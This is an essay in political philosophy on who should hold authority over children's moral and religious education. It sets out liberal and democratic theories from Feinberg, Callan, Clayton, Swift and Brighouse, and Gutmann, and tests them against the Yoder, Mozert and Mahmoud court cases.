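# Who should decide what values children are taught: democratic and liberal theories of educational authority

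## The question and the parties to it

Educational authority is the right to decide what adults teach a child. It differs from the power to influence a child, which friends, siblings and television all have without any right to it. Every society with compulsory schools has to place this right somewhere. In a free society the placing is awkward, because adults disagree about religion, morals and politics, and many of them hope that the next generation will take their side. Liberal philosophers start from the freedom of each person to live by his or her own convictions, and democratic philosophers from the right of citizens to govern themselves together. Both have proposed ways to divide educational authority, and four writers have done much to shape the debate since the 1980s: Amy Gutmann, William Galston, Eamonn Callan and Harry Brighouse. ("Liberal" has its old sense here, a politics built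 on individual liberty. It does not mean the American left, and some of what Galston wants schools to teach would please a good many conservatives.)

### Three questions and four parties

People who argue about schools tend to confuse three questions: what children should come to value, who has the right to decide that, and what the holder of that right may not do with it. Answering one does not settle the others. In much poor argument about schools, people treat a good answer to the first question as if it also settled the second. A mother may be right that children should learn to respect other faiths, but that does not entitle her to choose the books for her neighbour's son. A town may have every right to choose the books for its schools and still do wrong if it chooses them so that no child ever hears of a religion other than the majority's.

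Four parties claim some share of the authority. "The state" can mean a legislature, a national ministry or a county school board, which may disagree with one another. Parents usually know their children best and have to live with them. Teachers and principals have professional training and control much of what happens in the classroom. The fourth party is the child, or more exactly the adult the child will become. A six-year-old cannot direct her own schooling, but she will live with the results as an adult, so someone has to represent her interests until she can do so herself.

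Arguments for giving authority to any of these parties appeal to three interests. The child has an interest in a good life, now and later, which may include the chance to choose what kind of life it will be. Parents have an interest in living by their own convictions, which for many believers includes raising children in the faith. The public has an interest in fellow citizens who obey the law, tolerate one another and can judge the people who govern them. A party may appeal to an interest other than its own. A father who keeps his daughter out of a biology lesson will usually say that he does it for her sake, and the school board says the same when it insists that she attend. If parents hold authority for the child's sake, it ends where its use harms the child, but the limit is harder to find if they hold it partly for their own sake.

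### Disagreement, legitimacy and the trouble with children

Fowler's doctoral thesis, *Liberalism, Pluralism and Education* (2010), considers how a liberal state should school the children of a divided public. It begins with the English national curriculum, which committed schools to promoting, among other things, pupils' spiritual and moral development. Hardly anyone objects to this aim until spiritual development has to be defined. For some citizens it means respect for all faiths and attention to what they share. Others find that offensive because they want their children to learn the tenets of only one faith, and some atheists want no religious teaching at all. Fowler finds similar disagreement about respect for the environment, a duty that seems much less contentious. Some people think it demands a far more ascetic and local life, some think it demands attention to carbon emissions when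 they shop, and some deny that the planet is warming.

Philosophers call a dispute reasonable disagreement when sincere and competent people take different sides and more discussion is unlikely to bring them together. It is debatable whether every view in Fowler's list qualifies; denial of global warming looks like a weak candidate. The deepest disagreements are between comprehensive doctrines, a term from the American philosopher John Rawls, whose *Political Liberalism* (1993) shaped much of this debate. A comprehensive doctrine is a religious, moral or philosophical view that covers most of life, not only politics. Roman Catholicism is one, and so is a thoroughgoing atheist humanism. Fowler thinks a state that writes a common curriculum for people with different doctrines can go wrong in two ways. It may impose one group's view on everybody, most likely that of the politically and culturally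 dominant group. Or it may avoid every contested matter and end up with an empty curriculum.

Even if the view the state imposes is true, liberals will still object on grounds of legitimacy, the state's moral right to rule. Legitimacy depends on whether citizens can accept the state's power over them. It differs from justice, which concerns how people ought to treat one another, because a state could enforce perfectly just laws on a population that never freely accepted them. Rawls held that political power is proper only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens "may reasonably be expected to endorse".

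Brighouse (1998), in *Civic Education and Liberal Legitimacy*, breaks legitimacy into three conditions that he takes to be common ground among liberals. The first is that citizens would consent to the state if they were reasonable, informed and not too selfish. A state could meet this condition even if nobody actually consented to it, so he adds that the state should seek the actual consent of a majority, preferably a vast one. The third condition is that this consent be free and authentic. If a government persecuted its critics into silence, or put a "loyalty drug" in the water supply, it would have nearly everyone's agreement, possibly to arrangements that sensible people would have accepted anyway, but that agreement would not be evidence of its right to rule.

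Liberals divide more sharply over the related idea of autonomy, which is the capacity to examine one's own beliefs and way of life and to keep, revise or leave them on reflection. A woman who stays in her religious community after thinking hard about the world outside it is as autonomous as her sister who leaves. Some liberals think the state must ensure that schools teach the skills autonomy requires, and others think this is not the state's role. Brighouse argues that this dispute is separate from the one over civic education, the teaching meant to give future citizens the knowledge, habits and loyalties that their political order needs. The question of whether schools must make autonomy possible depends on how parents and the rest of society should share authority over upbringing, while the question of whether they may cultivate loyalty to the state depends on what makes the state legitimate.

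Theories of consent are hard to apply to children. Consent theorists look for terms that adults could accept given the doctrines they already hold. Fowler notes that political theory can assume adults have some comprehensive view, while children are still forming theirs. Waiting until children are grown and then asking them does not solve the problem, because schools will have helped to shape their answers. Brighouse observes that if the state teaches children to believe in its legitimacy, their later consent will be unsurprising, and it will be hard to feel confident that they gave it freely.

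The state cannot avoid the problem by standing back, because parents or other adults will then form the child's outlook. Parental influence raises at least as much doubt about whether the child's eventual convictions are his own. But the circularity is a particular problem for the liberal state because it rests its authority on consent, whereas parents do not ordinarily justify theirs by claiming that the child will one day have consented to it. Schools also help to produce the disagreements they are supposed to respond to. Fowler takes an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which some Quebecers demand compulsory French for children born in the province so that it will continue to have a French-speaking community. Fowler concludes that children must count as citizens whenever the state has to justify its power. This raises the separate difficulty of how to justify anything to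 a young child.

### Wisconsin v. Yoder

Philosophers have tested their views on two American lawsuits. In both, parents relied on the First Amendment, which bars government from prohibiting the free exercise of religion.

The earlier case came from New Glarus, Wisconsin, where the law required parents to keep children in school until the age of sixteen. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)* describes how three Amish fathers, Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, withdrew their children from public school after eighth grade. Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller were fifteen, and Vernon Yutzy was fourteen. The families belonged to Amish communities, which live by farming and keep apart from the modern world. A local court convicted the three men and fined each of them $5.

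The fathers wanted no high school at all for their children, public or private. Justice Samuel Alito recalled their reasons in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), a later U.S. Supreme Court case about religious parents and public schools. High school would put Amish teenagers among people hostile to Amish beliefs and under pressure to conform. It would also take them away from their community during the years when, in the Amish view, they should be growing into it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*, the fathers' lawyers granted that the compulsory schooling law might be valid for others and asked only for an exemption. Wisconsin replied that the Constitution protects religious belief but not religiously motivated action, and that the law applied to every citizen alike and singled out no religion.

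The families won by six votes to one. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that the state has a strong interest in universal schooling but denied that this interest overrides all others. The dispute concerned a year or two of school beyond the eighth grade for a community with three centuries of history, and Burger remarked that few other religious groups could make such a convincing case.

Justice William O. Douglas dissented, and his reasoning has interested philosophers at least as much as the ruling has. He wrote that the majority had assumed only the parents and the state had interests at stake, when the children had constitutional interests of their own. Three of his colleagues wrote to disagree with him, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. His dissent brought into the case the child as future adult, whom philosophers would later treat as a full party to the dispute.

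### Mozert v. Hawkins County

In early 1983 the school board of Hawkins County, Tennessee, adopted a series of readers published by Holt, Rinehart and Winston for grades one to eight. When the school year began, Vicki Frost, a mother of four and a born-again Christian, opened her daughter's sixth-grade reader and found a story about telepathy, which she objected to on religious grounds. The fullest account of what followed is in *Mozert v. Hawkins City Board of Education*, by Lively (1987), chief judge of the federal appeals court that decided the case.

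Frost spent more than 200 hours with the series and sorted her objections into seventeen categories. One was evolution, but others were less familiar. She objected to a passage describing Leonardo da Vinci as the creative mind that "came closest to the divine touch". She also objected to a poem about imagining oneself into other things, because she believed it is an occult practice for children to use imagination beyond the limits of scripture. Bob Mozert, the father the case is named after, disliked stories that reversed or erased the roles of men and women, and accounts of women famous for achievements outside the home.

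At first the principal let the children of objecting parents leave the room during reading and work from an older textbook. In November 1983 the board voted unanimously to end all such arrangements. Some of the children refused to read the new books, and the schools briefly suspended several of them. Seven families then sued, asking the court to let their own children sit out the lessons or use a different reader. They did not ask it to take the books away from anyone else's children.

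The families agreed that their children needed what the county called critical reading, which means weighing and comparing the ideas in a text as well as sounding out its words. The board accepted that the families' beliefs were sincere and that some passages offended them, but it denied that the offence burdened anyone's religion. In the superintendent's words, "exposure to something does not constitute teaching, indoctrination, opposition or promotion". The board's witnesses added that nobody could teach critical reading while avoiding everything these parents objected to.

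In 1986 the trial judge, Thomas Hull, found for the families. He held that the board had made them choose between their faith and a free public education, and that it could excuse the children without much disruption. He awarded $51,531, largely to cover the cost of other schools and the lawsuit. In August 1987 all three appeals judges voted to overturn his ruling, though not all for the same reasons.

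Lively relied on the distinction between exposure and compulsion. No teacher had required a child to affirm or deny a belief, or to perform a forbidden act. Pupils could use what the Bible says to answer any question about a story. He set *Yoder* aside because the Amish wanted to prepare their children for a separate farming community, whereas the Tennessee parents wanted theirs to have every skill needed for modern life. Those parents could also use church schools or teach at home, where Tennessee did not prescribe the curriculum. Judge Kennedy agreed and added a second ground. Even if the readers did burden the families' religion, the state's interest in having citizens who can think about hard moral questions was enough to justify it, as was its interest in avoiding disruption and religious division in the classroom.

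Judge Boggs voted with them but rejected much of their reasoning. Lively had taken Frost's testimony to mean that no treatment of certain subjects would satisfy her unless teachers also told her children that the other view was wrong. Boggs thought that a clever cross-examination had produced this impression. As he read the record, the families objected to the overall effect of the series and had never sought more than permission to opt out. He also thought that a religion can forbid reading a book, as the Catholic Church once did with its index of prohibited books, and that the burden on the families was therefore real. He still ruled for the board, because constitutional law at the time allowed a school board to say "my way or the highway". He added that the court had made no judgment on whether the board's decision was educationally or politically sound. Any philosophical use of the case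 has to begin with this distinction, because the judges settled what the board had the legal power to do, while theorists still disagree about whether it treated the families wrongly.

Boggs also found it odd that the winning board claimed a vital interest in how these children learned to read, yet told the court that everyone would be better off if they were not in its schools. Most of the children did leave, for home teaching, religious schools or public schools in other counties. One came back because his family could not pay for anything else.

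The Supreme Court declined to hear the families' appeal (Education Week, *Justices Turn Down Appeal in Tennessee Textbook Case*), and for decades it did not directly test Lively's distinction. The distinction lost much of its legal force in June 2025, when the Court decided *Mahmoud v. Taylor*. Parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, wanted to withdraw their children from lessons that used storybooks with gay and transgender characters. *Supreme Court rules parents can opt out children from LGBTQ storybooks* (Bomboy, 2025) reports that the justices voted six to three for the parents, who won a preliminary injunction, which protects them while the suit continues. Alito, writing for the majority, treated *Yoder* as a general principle and no longer as an exception for the Amish. He wrote that courts must ask whether a lesson substantially interferes with a child's religious development, and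 that whether it can be described as mere exposure is "not the touchstone". Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, drew the line between exposure and coercion roughly where Lively had.

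## What parents may claim, and what the child may claim against them

The judges in *Yoder* and *Mahmoud* assumed that parents have some right to direct a child's religious upbringing, and disagreed about how far it extends. Philosophers also ask where the right comes from, since a right that exists for the child's sake will have different limits from one that exists for the parents' sake. An invented case, more ordinary than either lawsuit, helps distinguish the theories. A couple raise their daughter Ruth in their faith. They love her, pray with her at bedtime and take her to church every Sunday. At five she starts at a small church school, which teaches her to read, count and treat people decently. While she is there, no teacher questions the faith or gives a sympathetic account of any other way to live.

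### A right that belongs to the parents

People who defend Ruth's parents often cite the law. O'Hear, in *Family and state in education*, quotes Article 26 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives parents "a prior right to choose the kind of education" their children receive. Kiska, in *Written evidence submitted by the Christian Legal Centre*, argues against a schools bill for England by citing the European Convention on Human Rights, which he reads as recognising parents' right to guide a child's religious upbringing. Such texts show that governments have promised parents something, but not why parents should have it. Article 26 also makes elementary schooling compulsory and requires education to promote tolerance among religious groups, so it cannot settle how far the prior right goes.

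In *Right and Wrong*, a book from the 1970s, the American legal philosopher Charles Fried treated the right to form a child's values as an extension of the right to form one's own. On his account, everyone may choose a plan of life without interference, and raising a child is part of a parent's plan, so interfering with the upbringing interferes with the parent's own liberty. Ruth's parents therefore do not have to show that the church school is good for her, any more than they have to show that going to church is good for them.

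The argument is weak where it moves from parents' authority over their own lives to authority over their child's. A man's plan of life may include marrying a particular woman or converting his neighbours, but that gives him no authority over any of them. Brighouse answers Fried along these lines, arguing that children do not have the duties of adults but count equally with them, and independently of their connection to anybody else. A liberal who let the tie between parent and child cancel this would exempt every citizen's formative years from liberal principles. In *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion*, Swift (2020) asks why a man may raise his own child in his religion when nobody thinks he may do so with another man's child.

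Stephen Gilles, an American law professor, defended parents on broader grounds in *On Educating Children: A Parentalist Manifesto* (1996). He wanted the state to defer to parents' educational choices unless those choices are plainly unreasonable. He argued that parents care more about their child than officials do and will try harder to do right by her. He also treated teaching one's own child as a kind of speech, which government should be as reluctant to control as any other speech. The argument from devotion is good, but it concerns the child's interests, so it cannot support a right that parents hold for their own sake. The argument from speech could support such a right, but freedom of speech does not normally include a right to an audience that, like Ruth, cannot leave.

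Other philosophers look for a parental interest strong enough to do what Fried's analogy could not. Galston appeals to expressive liberty, the freedom to live by one's own deepest beliefs about what gives life value. In *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children*, Hohl (2025) describes Colin Macleod's view that parents have an interest in extending themselves creatively through their children. This interest lets them give their own conception of the good a provisional head start, but not shield the child from other influences or from criticism of the parents' view. So even on a theory built around what parents want from parenthood, Ruth's school looks hard to defend. Swift objects to the interest itself, because adults can express themselves or leave something of themselves behind in many ways, most of which do not require control over another human being.

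### Parents as the best guardians

Children can be left with their parents even if parents have no basic right to raise them. Richard Arneson, an American philosopher whom Brighouse credits with a clear statement of this view, and Brighouse in 1998 treat parents only as guardians. On this view, a child cannot protect her own interests, so somebody else must have the authority to do it. That authority should go to whoever will use it best, which in most normal cases means the parents. Their claim to it depends entirely on their fitness for the role.

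This view easily explains why a court may take a child from a violent home, but it gives much less guidance on how much authority a good guardian should have. Brighouse thinks that the child's interests oblige the state to offer her the skills of autonomy, whatever her parents prefer. The political theorist Shelley Burtt also starts from the child's interests, but would have schools defer to religious parents. Brighouse concedes that any argument about which arrangement serves children best must be somewhat speculative. In Ruth's case, the question is whether children from devout and loving homes do better at a school that reinforces what they learn at home or at one that also introduces them to other ways of life. A defender of her school will talk about security and consistent moral guidance. A critic will ask what becomes of her if she stops believing at nineteen and has no idea how anyone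 else lives. Both are making predictions, and the answer may differ from child to child.

The guardian view also leaves parents with no stake of their own. If parents are only the best guardians available, they have no grounds for complaint if better ones become available. Swift imagines a proposal to ban parenting and have children raised by robots that do it as well as human parents, or even a little better. Many people would resist, and he thinks their resistance need not be selfish, because raising a child adds so much to so many lives.

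### Family Values: what the relationship needs

Brighouse later developed a richer account with Adam Swift in *Family Values* (2014), which Swift has since applied to religion. They ask why children should have parents at all, when a society could use communal nurseries or well-run state homes. They argue that a relationship both intimate and authoritative produces benefits that no other arrangement can, which they call familial relationship goods. A child learns self-control and empathy by identifying with an adult who loves her and whom she wants to resemble, and shift workers cannot easily take that adult's place. The adult benefits too. A parent is a fiduciary, someone with a duty to act for another person's interests, and Swift thinks that playing this role for a child who loves you is a distinctive source of flourishing. Adults therefore have an interest of their own in being parents,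 but it is an interest in looking after a child well and gives them no claim to have her turn out like them.

This gives a test for any right that parents claim. They have it, as parents, if their relationship with the child needs it to flourish. A father who chose every supper and bedtime story from an official manual would show his child little of himself to love, so parents need to make many choices without others monitoring them, and sometimes without monitoring themselves. By the same test, Ruth's parents may say grace at table, keep the food rules of their religion and let her see what they believe, because she would hardly know them if they hid what matters most in their lives. Swift accepts that this is bound to influence her religious views.

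He denies that parents may aim at that influence for its own sake. A mother may share her faith so that she and her daughter can be close, but if she sets out to make her daughter a believer, she has misunderstood what her authority is for. Parents should, however, deliberately teach a child to be honest and to treat people of other religions as her equals, because she will owe this to others whatever she comes to believe about God. A child who adores her parents may find it unthinkable to differ from them, so the attachment that helps her to become autonomous also threatens her autonomy. Parents must therefore make sure that she encounters other beliefs at suitable ages and could adopt one without excessive distress.

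Ruth's school fails this test fairly clearly. It is hard to see how her closeness to her parents could depend on what her teachers leave out, and their silence makes it harder for her parents to fulfil the duty Swift gives them. The account is less convincing about the home. Swift grants that a loving mother who thinks God is good for her child will unthinkingly nudge the child towards God, and he sees nothing wrong with that. The nudge apparently becomes illegitimate once she notices it and continues for the same reason as before. He also grants that a mother who believes her daughter faces damnation cannot set that belief aside completely without withholding some of the love the child needs. And he admits that his theory will not persuade parents who care more that a child follows the true path than that she can judge for herself whether it is true, because it makes helping children become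 autonomous part of a parent's job, which these parents deny.

### Feinberg's open future

The theories so far start with the parents' claims and derive the child's from them. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg started with the child in his 1980 essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future*. He argued that a small girl can have a right to choose her own religion or career before she can exercise it, because other people can already violate it. Someone who cripples a baby too young to walk, for example, has violated a right that the baby would have used later. Feinberg called these anticipatory autonomy rights, and he thought of adults as holding them in trust until the child grows up. Schooling that prepares a child for only one way of life violates them too, by closing off other options before she can consider them.

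*Compulsory Autonomy-Promoting Education* (Schinkel, 2010) quotes Feinberg's conclusion that state officials cannot properly choose the influences that are best for a child. They "can only insist that all public influences be kept open" and that every accredited school acquaint its pupils with many different ways of living and many judgments of them. Under this requirement, Ruth's school would lose its accreditation. Feinberg defends his position by appealing to the child's own good, which he understands as self-fulfilment.

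In a 2003 article that took Feinberg's title and added a question mark, the philosopher Claudia Mills argued that no upbringing keeps all futures open, and that parents who tried to provide one would do their child no favour. One reason is that a child's time is limited. A girl who spends her evenings at the piano can't spend them training as a gymnast, and by fifteen it is too late for her to start a gymnastics career. Another reason, which matters more for religion, is that some options require depth. A child who samples a new faith every few months won't come to know any of them as a believer does, so she loses the chance that Ruth has to grow up at home in a tradition. There is also no obvious way to count futures and see which childhood leaves more of them open.

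Mills's objection holds against any version of the right that requires parents to maximise options, and Feinberg did write in those terms. It does not defeat a more modest right to know enough about other lives, and to be skilled enough in judging them, to be able to leave. Ruth's school may threaten that right, though her bedtime prayers do not. Feinberg's case also depends on a society in which people need autonomy to flourish, and Schinkel asks why such a society should not be free to become one where they need it less.

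### Callan and ethical servility

In *Creating Citizens* (1997), Eamonn Callan focuses on the relation between the grown child and the parents who formed her, rather than on how many options she has. He wants an account that takes the parents seriously too. Many people regard raising children as central to their lives and experience success or failure in it as their own. For a believer, bringing up a child in the faith can be as much a matter of conscience as worship is. Callan therefore thinks that a theory based only on the child's interests leaves out part of what parents lose when the state overrules them.

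1. Parents have a serious interest of their own in raising children by their convictions, and the state needs a strong reason to interfere with it.
2. That interest matters because it matters that people run their own lives. The child will one day have the same claim to run hers, so the parents' right cannot include a right to take that away from her.
3. An upbringing makes a person ethically servile if it leaves her unable to question the ideals a parent instilled, typically because she has learned to recoil from the alternatives without understanding them.
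4. An ethically servile adult remains subject to her parents' will, even if she is content and they no longer give her orders.
5. Parents therefore have no right to raise a child to be ethically servile.
6. To guard against servility, a child must at some stage study ways of life that conflict with her family's, with enough sympathy to see their appeal and enough criticism to see their faults.
7. Parents therefore have no right to refuse schooling that provides this.

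The second premise uses Fried's own starting point against him, because if liberty gives parents a claim, it gives the child one as well. Green (2004), reviewing the book, admires Callan for explaining autonomy through its opposite, servility. Hardly anyone has met a person who lives entirely by rules of his own making, and such a person would probably be a poor neighbour, but most people can recognise servility and find it offensive.

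One objection to the third premise is that a well-raised adult may be unable to take seriously the idea that cruelty is fine, and nobody calls her servile. Callan can reply that her conviction does not depend on ignorance of the alternative, but then servility depends on ignorance, and a critic can ask how much ignorance makes a person servile. The sixth premise is partly a claim about psychology. Ruth may have an atheist uncle or access to library books, and she may be able to question her parents' faith even though her school never helped her to do it. Schinkel thinks that none of the liberal arguments justifies making autonomy-promoting education compulsory, and he finds that some of them rest on evidence nobody has supplied. He also notes that Callan's position is ambiguous, since some of Callan's remarks favour compulsion and others favour a less intrusive approach.

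Green thinks the Tennessee parents in *Mozert* wanted to produce this servility. That seems too hasty, because they agreed that their children needed critical reading, and Judge Boggs understood them to be asking only to opt out of one series of books. Ruth's case suits Callan's argument better. He does not object to the prayers or the Sundays, and because he asks for serious study of other lives only "at some stage", he could also accept her first years at the church school. He could not accept a whole childhood there unless she got that study somewhere else.

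### Clayton: parents under the same rule as the state

Feinberg and Callan accept a devout upbringing if the child will later be able to question and reject it. But Matthew Clayton, a political theorist at the University of Warwick, argues in *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing* (2013) that it is wrong to enrol a child in a religion even if her parents also equip her to leave it. Enrolment includes baptising her and encouraging her to pray or believe, when the aim is to make her an adherent. Clayton thinks atheists who raise a child to reject religion do the same wrong.

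Clayton starts from a restraint that many liberals already place on governments. Perfectionism here is the view that those in authority may use their power to steer people towards the life that is in fact best for them. Anti-perfectionists deny governments this power even when the government is right about what is best. They argue that because people do not choose the state they are born into, and it coerces them, they should at least be able to endorse the principles by which it rules. Clayton observes that children do not choose their families either, and that parents force them to do things and shape their values and prospects. He concludes that if the restraint applies to the state for these reasons, it should apply to parents too.

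An obvious reply is that when a state makes an adult worship, it overrides convictions he already holds, while a toddler has none. Clayton answers that Ruth will have convictions later, and that it is morally troubling if she then rejects, on reflection, the ends her parents made her serve. Her parents have a weighty reason to avoid this, but they cannot rule it out. Free people reach different conclusions about religion because of what Rawls called the burdens of judgment, the reasons why sincere and competent people disagree about how to live, so nobody can predict what a child who learns to think for herself will conclude. Since her parents can raise her adequately without enrolling her, they have a weighty reason to do so.

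Clayton still wants parents to develop the child's ability to form and pursue her own goals, up to a sufficient level. They must also give her a sense of justice, and here he allows the immersion that he forbids in religion. A person's claim to set her own ends depends on her respecting other people's, so parents may raise a child to be fair whether or not she later approves. In his latest book, *Independence for Children* (2025), Clayton describes the aim as an upbringing from which children are not alienated later in life. He argues that religious schools ought to be phased out, and he extends his view to how parents handle work, consumption, gender and food. On this view, Ruth's parents go wrong well before they choose a school.

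For many families, having a religion involves doing what Clayton forbids, and critics have long counted this against him. It is some evidence against his view, though common opinion about the family has been wrong before. One better objection is that a child cannot understand religious commitment from the outside. Clayton answers that learning to be just will teach her what it is to take a commitment seriously. That may be so, but it will not teach her what it is like to pray, even though he wants to protect her choice about prayer.

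Another difficulty for Clayton is that people can also regret what their parents withheld. A woman whose parents kept her out of their church may come to faith at thirty and resent having missed a religious childhood. Clayton can truthfully reply that her parents never made her serve an end she now rejects, but that may not console her. His argument works only if imposing an end on a child is worse than withholding one, and a believer has no obvious reason to accept that.

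An adult's rejection of his upbringing does not show that his parents had no right to give it to him. The British philosopher of education Paul Hirst judged that his parents had wronged him by indoctrinating him in their religion and stifling his emotions, but according to *The Aims of Upbringing, Reasonable Affect, and Parental Rights*, he concluded that they had a right to bring him up that way. The paper calls this surprising and offers a different assessment, but Hirst's verdict is at least coherent, because people have a right to do some things that they ought not to do.

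### Recent replies

In a careful recent reply to Clayton, Hohl keeps his concern for the child. She thinks that many of his critics fail to address his main objection because they defend actions, such as taking a child to church, while he objects chiefly to a motive. Clayton could allow parents to choose a religious school because it is close by. He and Swift both rule out parents' usual reason, which is that they believe their own view is correct and want the child to share it.

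Clayton compares children with patients in a coma. A surgeon who could improve an unconscious woman's nose should wait until she wakes up and ask her. Hohl replies that children, unlike these patients, form values while their reasoning is still developing, and they argue back. She therefore distinguishes trying to influence a child from trying to control what she ends up believing. Parents may try to persuade if they encourage questions, tell the truth, speak respectfully of other views, do not penalize disagreement and do not make the child profess what she doesn't believe. They must also make sure that she has other significant influences that they do not control.

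This view protects less of ordinary religious life than one might expect. Hohl considers the objection that small children do not weigh reasons, and that a child who prays before dinner and goes to church every week may become a Christian before she realizes it. Hohl agrees that such conditioning is wrong. On her view, families may celebrate Christmas and keep traditional meals, but religious schooling that aims at belief is not allowed. Ruth's parents could tell her why they believe and hope that she will too, but they would have to give up their school and perhaps some of the bedtime prayers.

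Others have defended parents more directly. Hohl reports that Tim Fowler, in work later than his thesis, thinks parents should steer a child towards a good life because consumer culture may otherwise steer the child towards an empty one. Hohl replies that this assumes parents can reliably tell which lives are better, which is exactly what people dispute about religion. Michael Hand defends the right of parents to raise children in their faith and doubts that it does them significant harm. Tillson (2024), in *Autonomy, rationality, and religious initiation*, replies that a system of connected beliefs is hard to revise once a child has absorbed it. He also discusses Anca Gheaus's proposal that adults may initiate a child into several contradictory faiths. This would give Ruth some insider's knowledge of more than one religion, but few believers would recognise her childhood as one within their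 own faith.

Most of these writers are describing what parents may morally do, which is a separate question from what the law should forbid. Hohl points out that the state often cannot check parents' motives and would probably have to be overly intrusive to try. An inspector can read the syllabus at Ruth's school but cannot find out why her parents pray with her. Chris Mills (not the critic of Feinberg) draws a similar line on principle. *The Case for Restricted Perfectionism in Upbringing* (Mills 2023) defends perfectionism in parenting but rejects it in education. On this view, Ruth's parents could go on raising her as a believer at home, but they could not choose a school for her that does the same.

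## Gutmann: authority shared and limited

Amy Gutmann, an American political theorist, sees Ruth as a future citizen who will vote and help decide what other people's children learn. Most of the other writers who disagree about Ruth's upbringing ask what her parents owe her. In *Democratic Education* (1987, revised 1999), Gutmann asks who should have authority over the education of future citizens, and what the moral limits of that authority are. She does not answer by describing her ideal school, because other citizens have ideals too. People may raise their own children by a moral ideal and campaign for it in school board elections. But in *Supplement For Third Class*, Bruce Hauptli, who has taught a course on the book, quotes Gutmann's remark that her own ideal would translate directly into policy only if every other citizen agreed with her.

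### Three theories she rejects

In what Gutmann calls the family state, government takes the part of a parent. She models it on Plato's ideal city, where philosophers who know the one good life for human beings raise children to recognise and want it. Gutmann argues that even if the rulers are right, they violate democratic principles when they impose the good life on people they have not persuaded. The life that is best for people with a perfect upbringing may also be a poor one for people with an ordinary one. Parents and citizens have a claim to pass on some of what they value, even when they are mistaken. Gutmann thus does not rely on the usual liberal objection that nobody knows the one good life, as the law professor Suzanna Sherry points out in *Republican Citizenship in a Democratic Society* (1988), her review of the book.

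In 1993 Gutmann added that societies united by a comprehensive common good have always been repressive and discriminatory. Her examples are the Puritans of Salem, who hunted witches, and the Moral Majority, an American conservative movement that opposed tolerance of homosexuality. Two examples cannot support such a broad claim, but her argument about authority does not depend on it.

The state of families gives parents full authority over education, so Ruth would learn whatever her parents chose. Gutmann finds versions of this view in John Locke, Thomas Aquinas and Charles Fried. Its defenders argue either that parents best protect their children's interests or that they have a natural right to educate them. She replies that nobody can count on racist parents, for example, to teach a child to reason about politics, and that a child belongs to a political community as well as to a family.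 She also thinks that the diversity of such a society is superficial. A town might have twenty sects that each school their own children, but the children would learn nothing from one another. To benefit from the town's diversity, they would have to encounter it and learn enough mutual respect to live with it.

The state of individuals, which she associates with John Stuart Mill, hands education to professionals. They are to give each child the widest possible choice among lives while favouring none of them. The legal philosopher Bruce Ackerman put the idea in a phrase that Gutmann quotes in *Democracy & Democratic Education* (1993), a short restatement of her theory: we have no right to treat future citizens as if we were "master gardeners" who can tell weeds from flowers. (Mill is an awkward patron for this view. Gutmann herself notes in that essay that he never defended liberty by appealing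 to neutrality.)

Gutmann objects that wide choice and neutrality often conflict. A child may have more options, and a more satisfying life, if her school favours the values of the society she will live in. A person also needs some sense of who she is before she can choose rationally. Gutmann particularly criticises "values clarification", a teaching method once widespread in American schools, which treats every moral opinion as equally worthy. In her view, it teaches children that nobody can say whose opinion is right, even though a pupil who denies that other people are his equals needs criticism. Finally, she applies to the liberals the argument she made against Plato. Even if they are right about the value of freedom, that does not entitle them to override parents and citizens who also value other things.

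### Who gets what share

Sherry shows that Gutmann builds her theory, the democratic state of education, from what she thinks is right in each rival theory. In her theory, schools may shape children's character, as Plato wanted, as long as it is the character of a democratic citizen. Parents may pass on their own vision of a good life. Children must also learn to judge ways of life other than the one they start with, as liberals insist.

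Citizens exercise their share of authority at several levels of government. Congress should set minimum national standards, and states and local boards should carry them out and add to them. Sherry cites a footnote in which Gutmann lists some of the requirements states had added by the 1980s. Maine required schools to teach "virtue and morality" for at least half an hour a week, and Wisconsin required lessons on the vitamin content of dairy products. Even if these laws are silly, that doesn't give anyone the right to overrule them. People who govern themselves will sometimes govern badly, but Gutmann values self-government for itself as well as for its results.

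Gutmann lets parents direct moral education at home largely free from outside control. They may also use private schools, including religious ones, if those schools teach a common set of democratic values. Hauptli (2026), in *Supplement for the Fifth Class*, quotes Gutmann's view that public schools would do well to excuse some children from practices their parents object to, as long as this does not make the school repressive or discriminatory. Gutmann considers such exemptions good policy but does not want to make them a constitutional right. Professional educators hold the remaining share of authority, and she counts on teachers to resist majorities that want schools to teach only the majority's beliefs.

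Gutmann denies parents, majorities and educators the final say, each for a different reason. Parents who had it could deny a child the education that her fellow citizens owe her. A majority that had it could raise a generation unable to govern itself. Educators who claimed it would be making, on a smaller scale, Plato's argument that those who know best should rule.

The 1993 essay rejects anyone's claim to "exclusive (or ultimate)" authority, yet it gives democratic governments "ultimate" responsibility for preventing repression and discrimination in all schools, public or private. These statements are consistent if governments must enforce these limits but do not choose everything taught within them, though the difference may be hard to see for a parent whose child's school has failed an inspection.

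### Conscious social reproduction and its three principles

Gutmann's central ideal is conscious social reproduction, in which citizens deliberately shape together how the next generation is educated. She wrote in 1993 that a society should support the educational practices its citizens have collectively and consciously agreed to, provided that those practices also prepare future citizens to participate intelligently in politics. Citizens may change what they pass on rather than replicate it, and they must do so where existing practice is repressive or discriminatory. Gutmann derives a principle from each word of "conscious social reproduction".

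Conscious social reproduction requires that education not be repressive. The rule of nonrepression forbids the government, or any smaller group, from using education "unnecessarily to restrict rational deliberation" about different ways to live and kinds of society. The rule also requires the state to cultivate the ability to deliberate, so a school that merely left its pupils alone would not satisfy it. Schools may still teach truthfulness, nonviolence, toleration and mutual respect, because Gutmann thinks people need these virtues to deliberate.

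Everyone must receive such an education if the whole society, and not just its dominant part, is to reproduce itself. The general principle of nondiscrimination forbids the state or any group to deny someone an educational good on grounds irrelevant to that good's legitimate social purpose. A school orchestra may turn away a girl because she cannot play the violin, but not because of where her parents come from. Applied to preparation for citizenship, the principle becomes one of nonexclusion, which means that no educable child may go without an education adequate for taking part in democratic politics, whatever the child's race, religion or sex, and however little interest the parents take.

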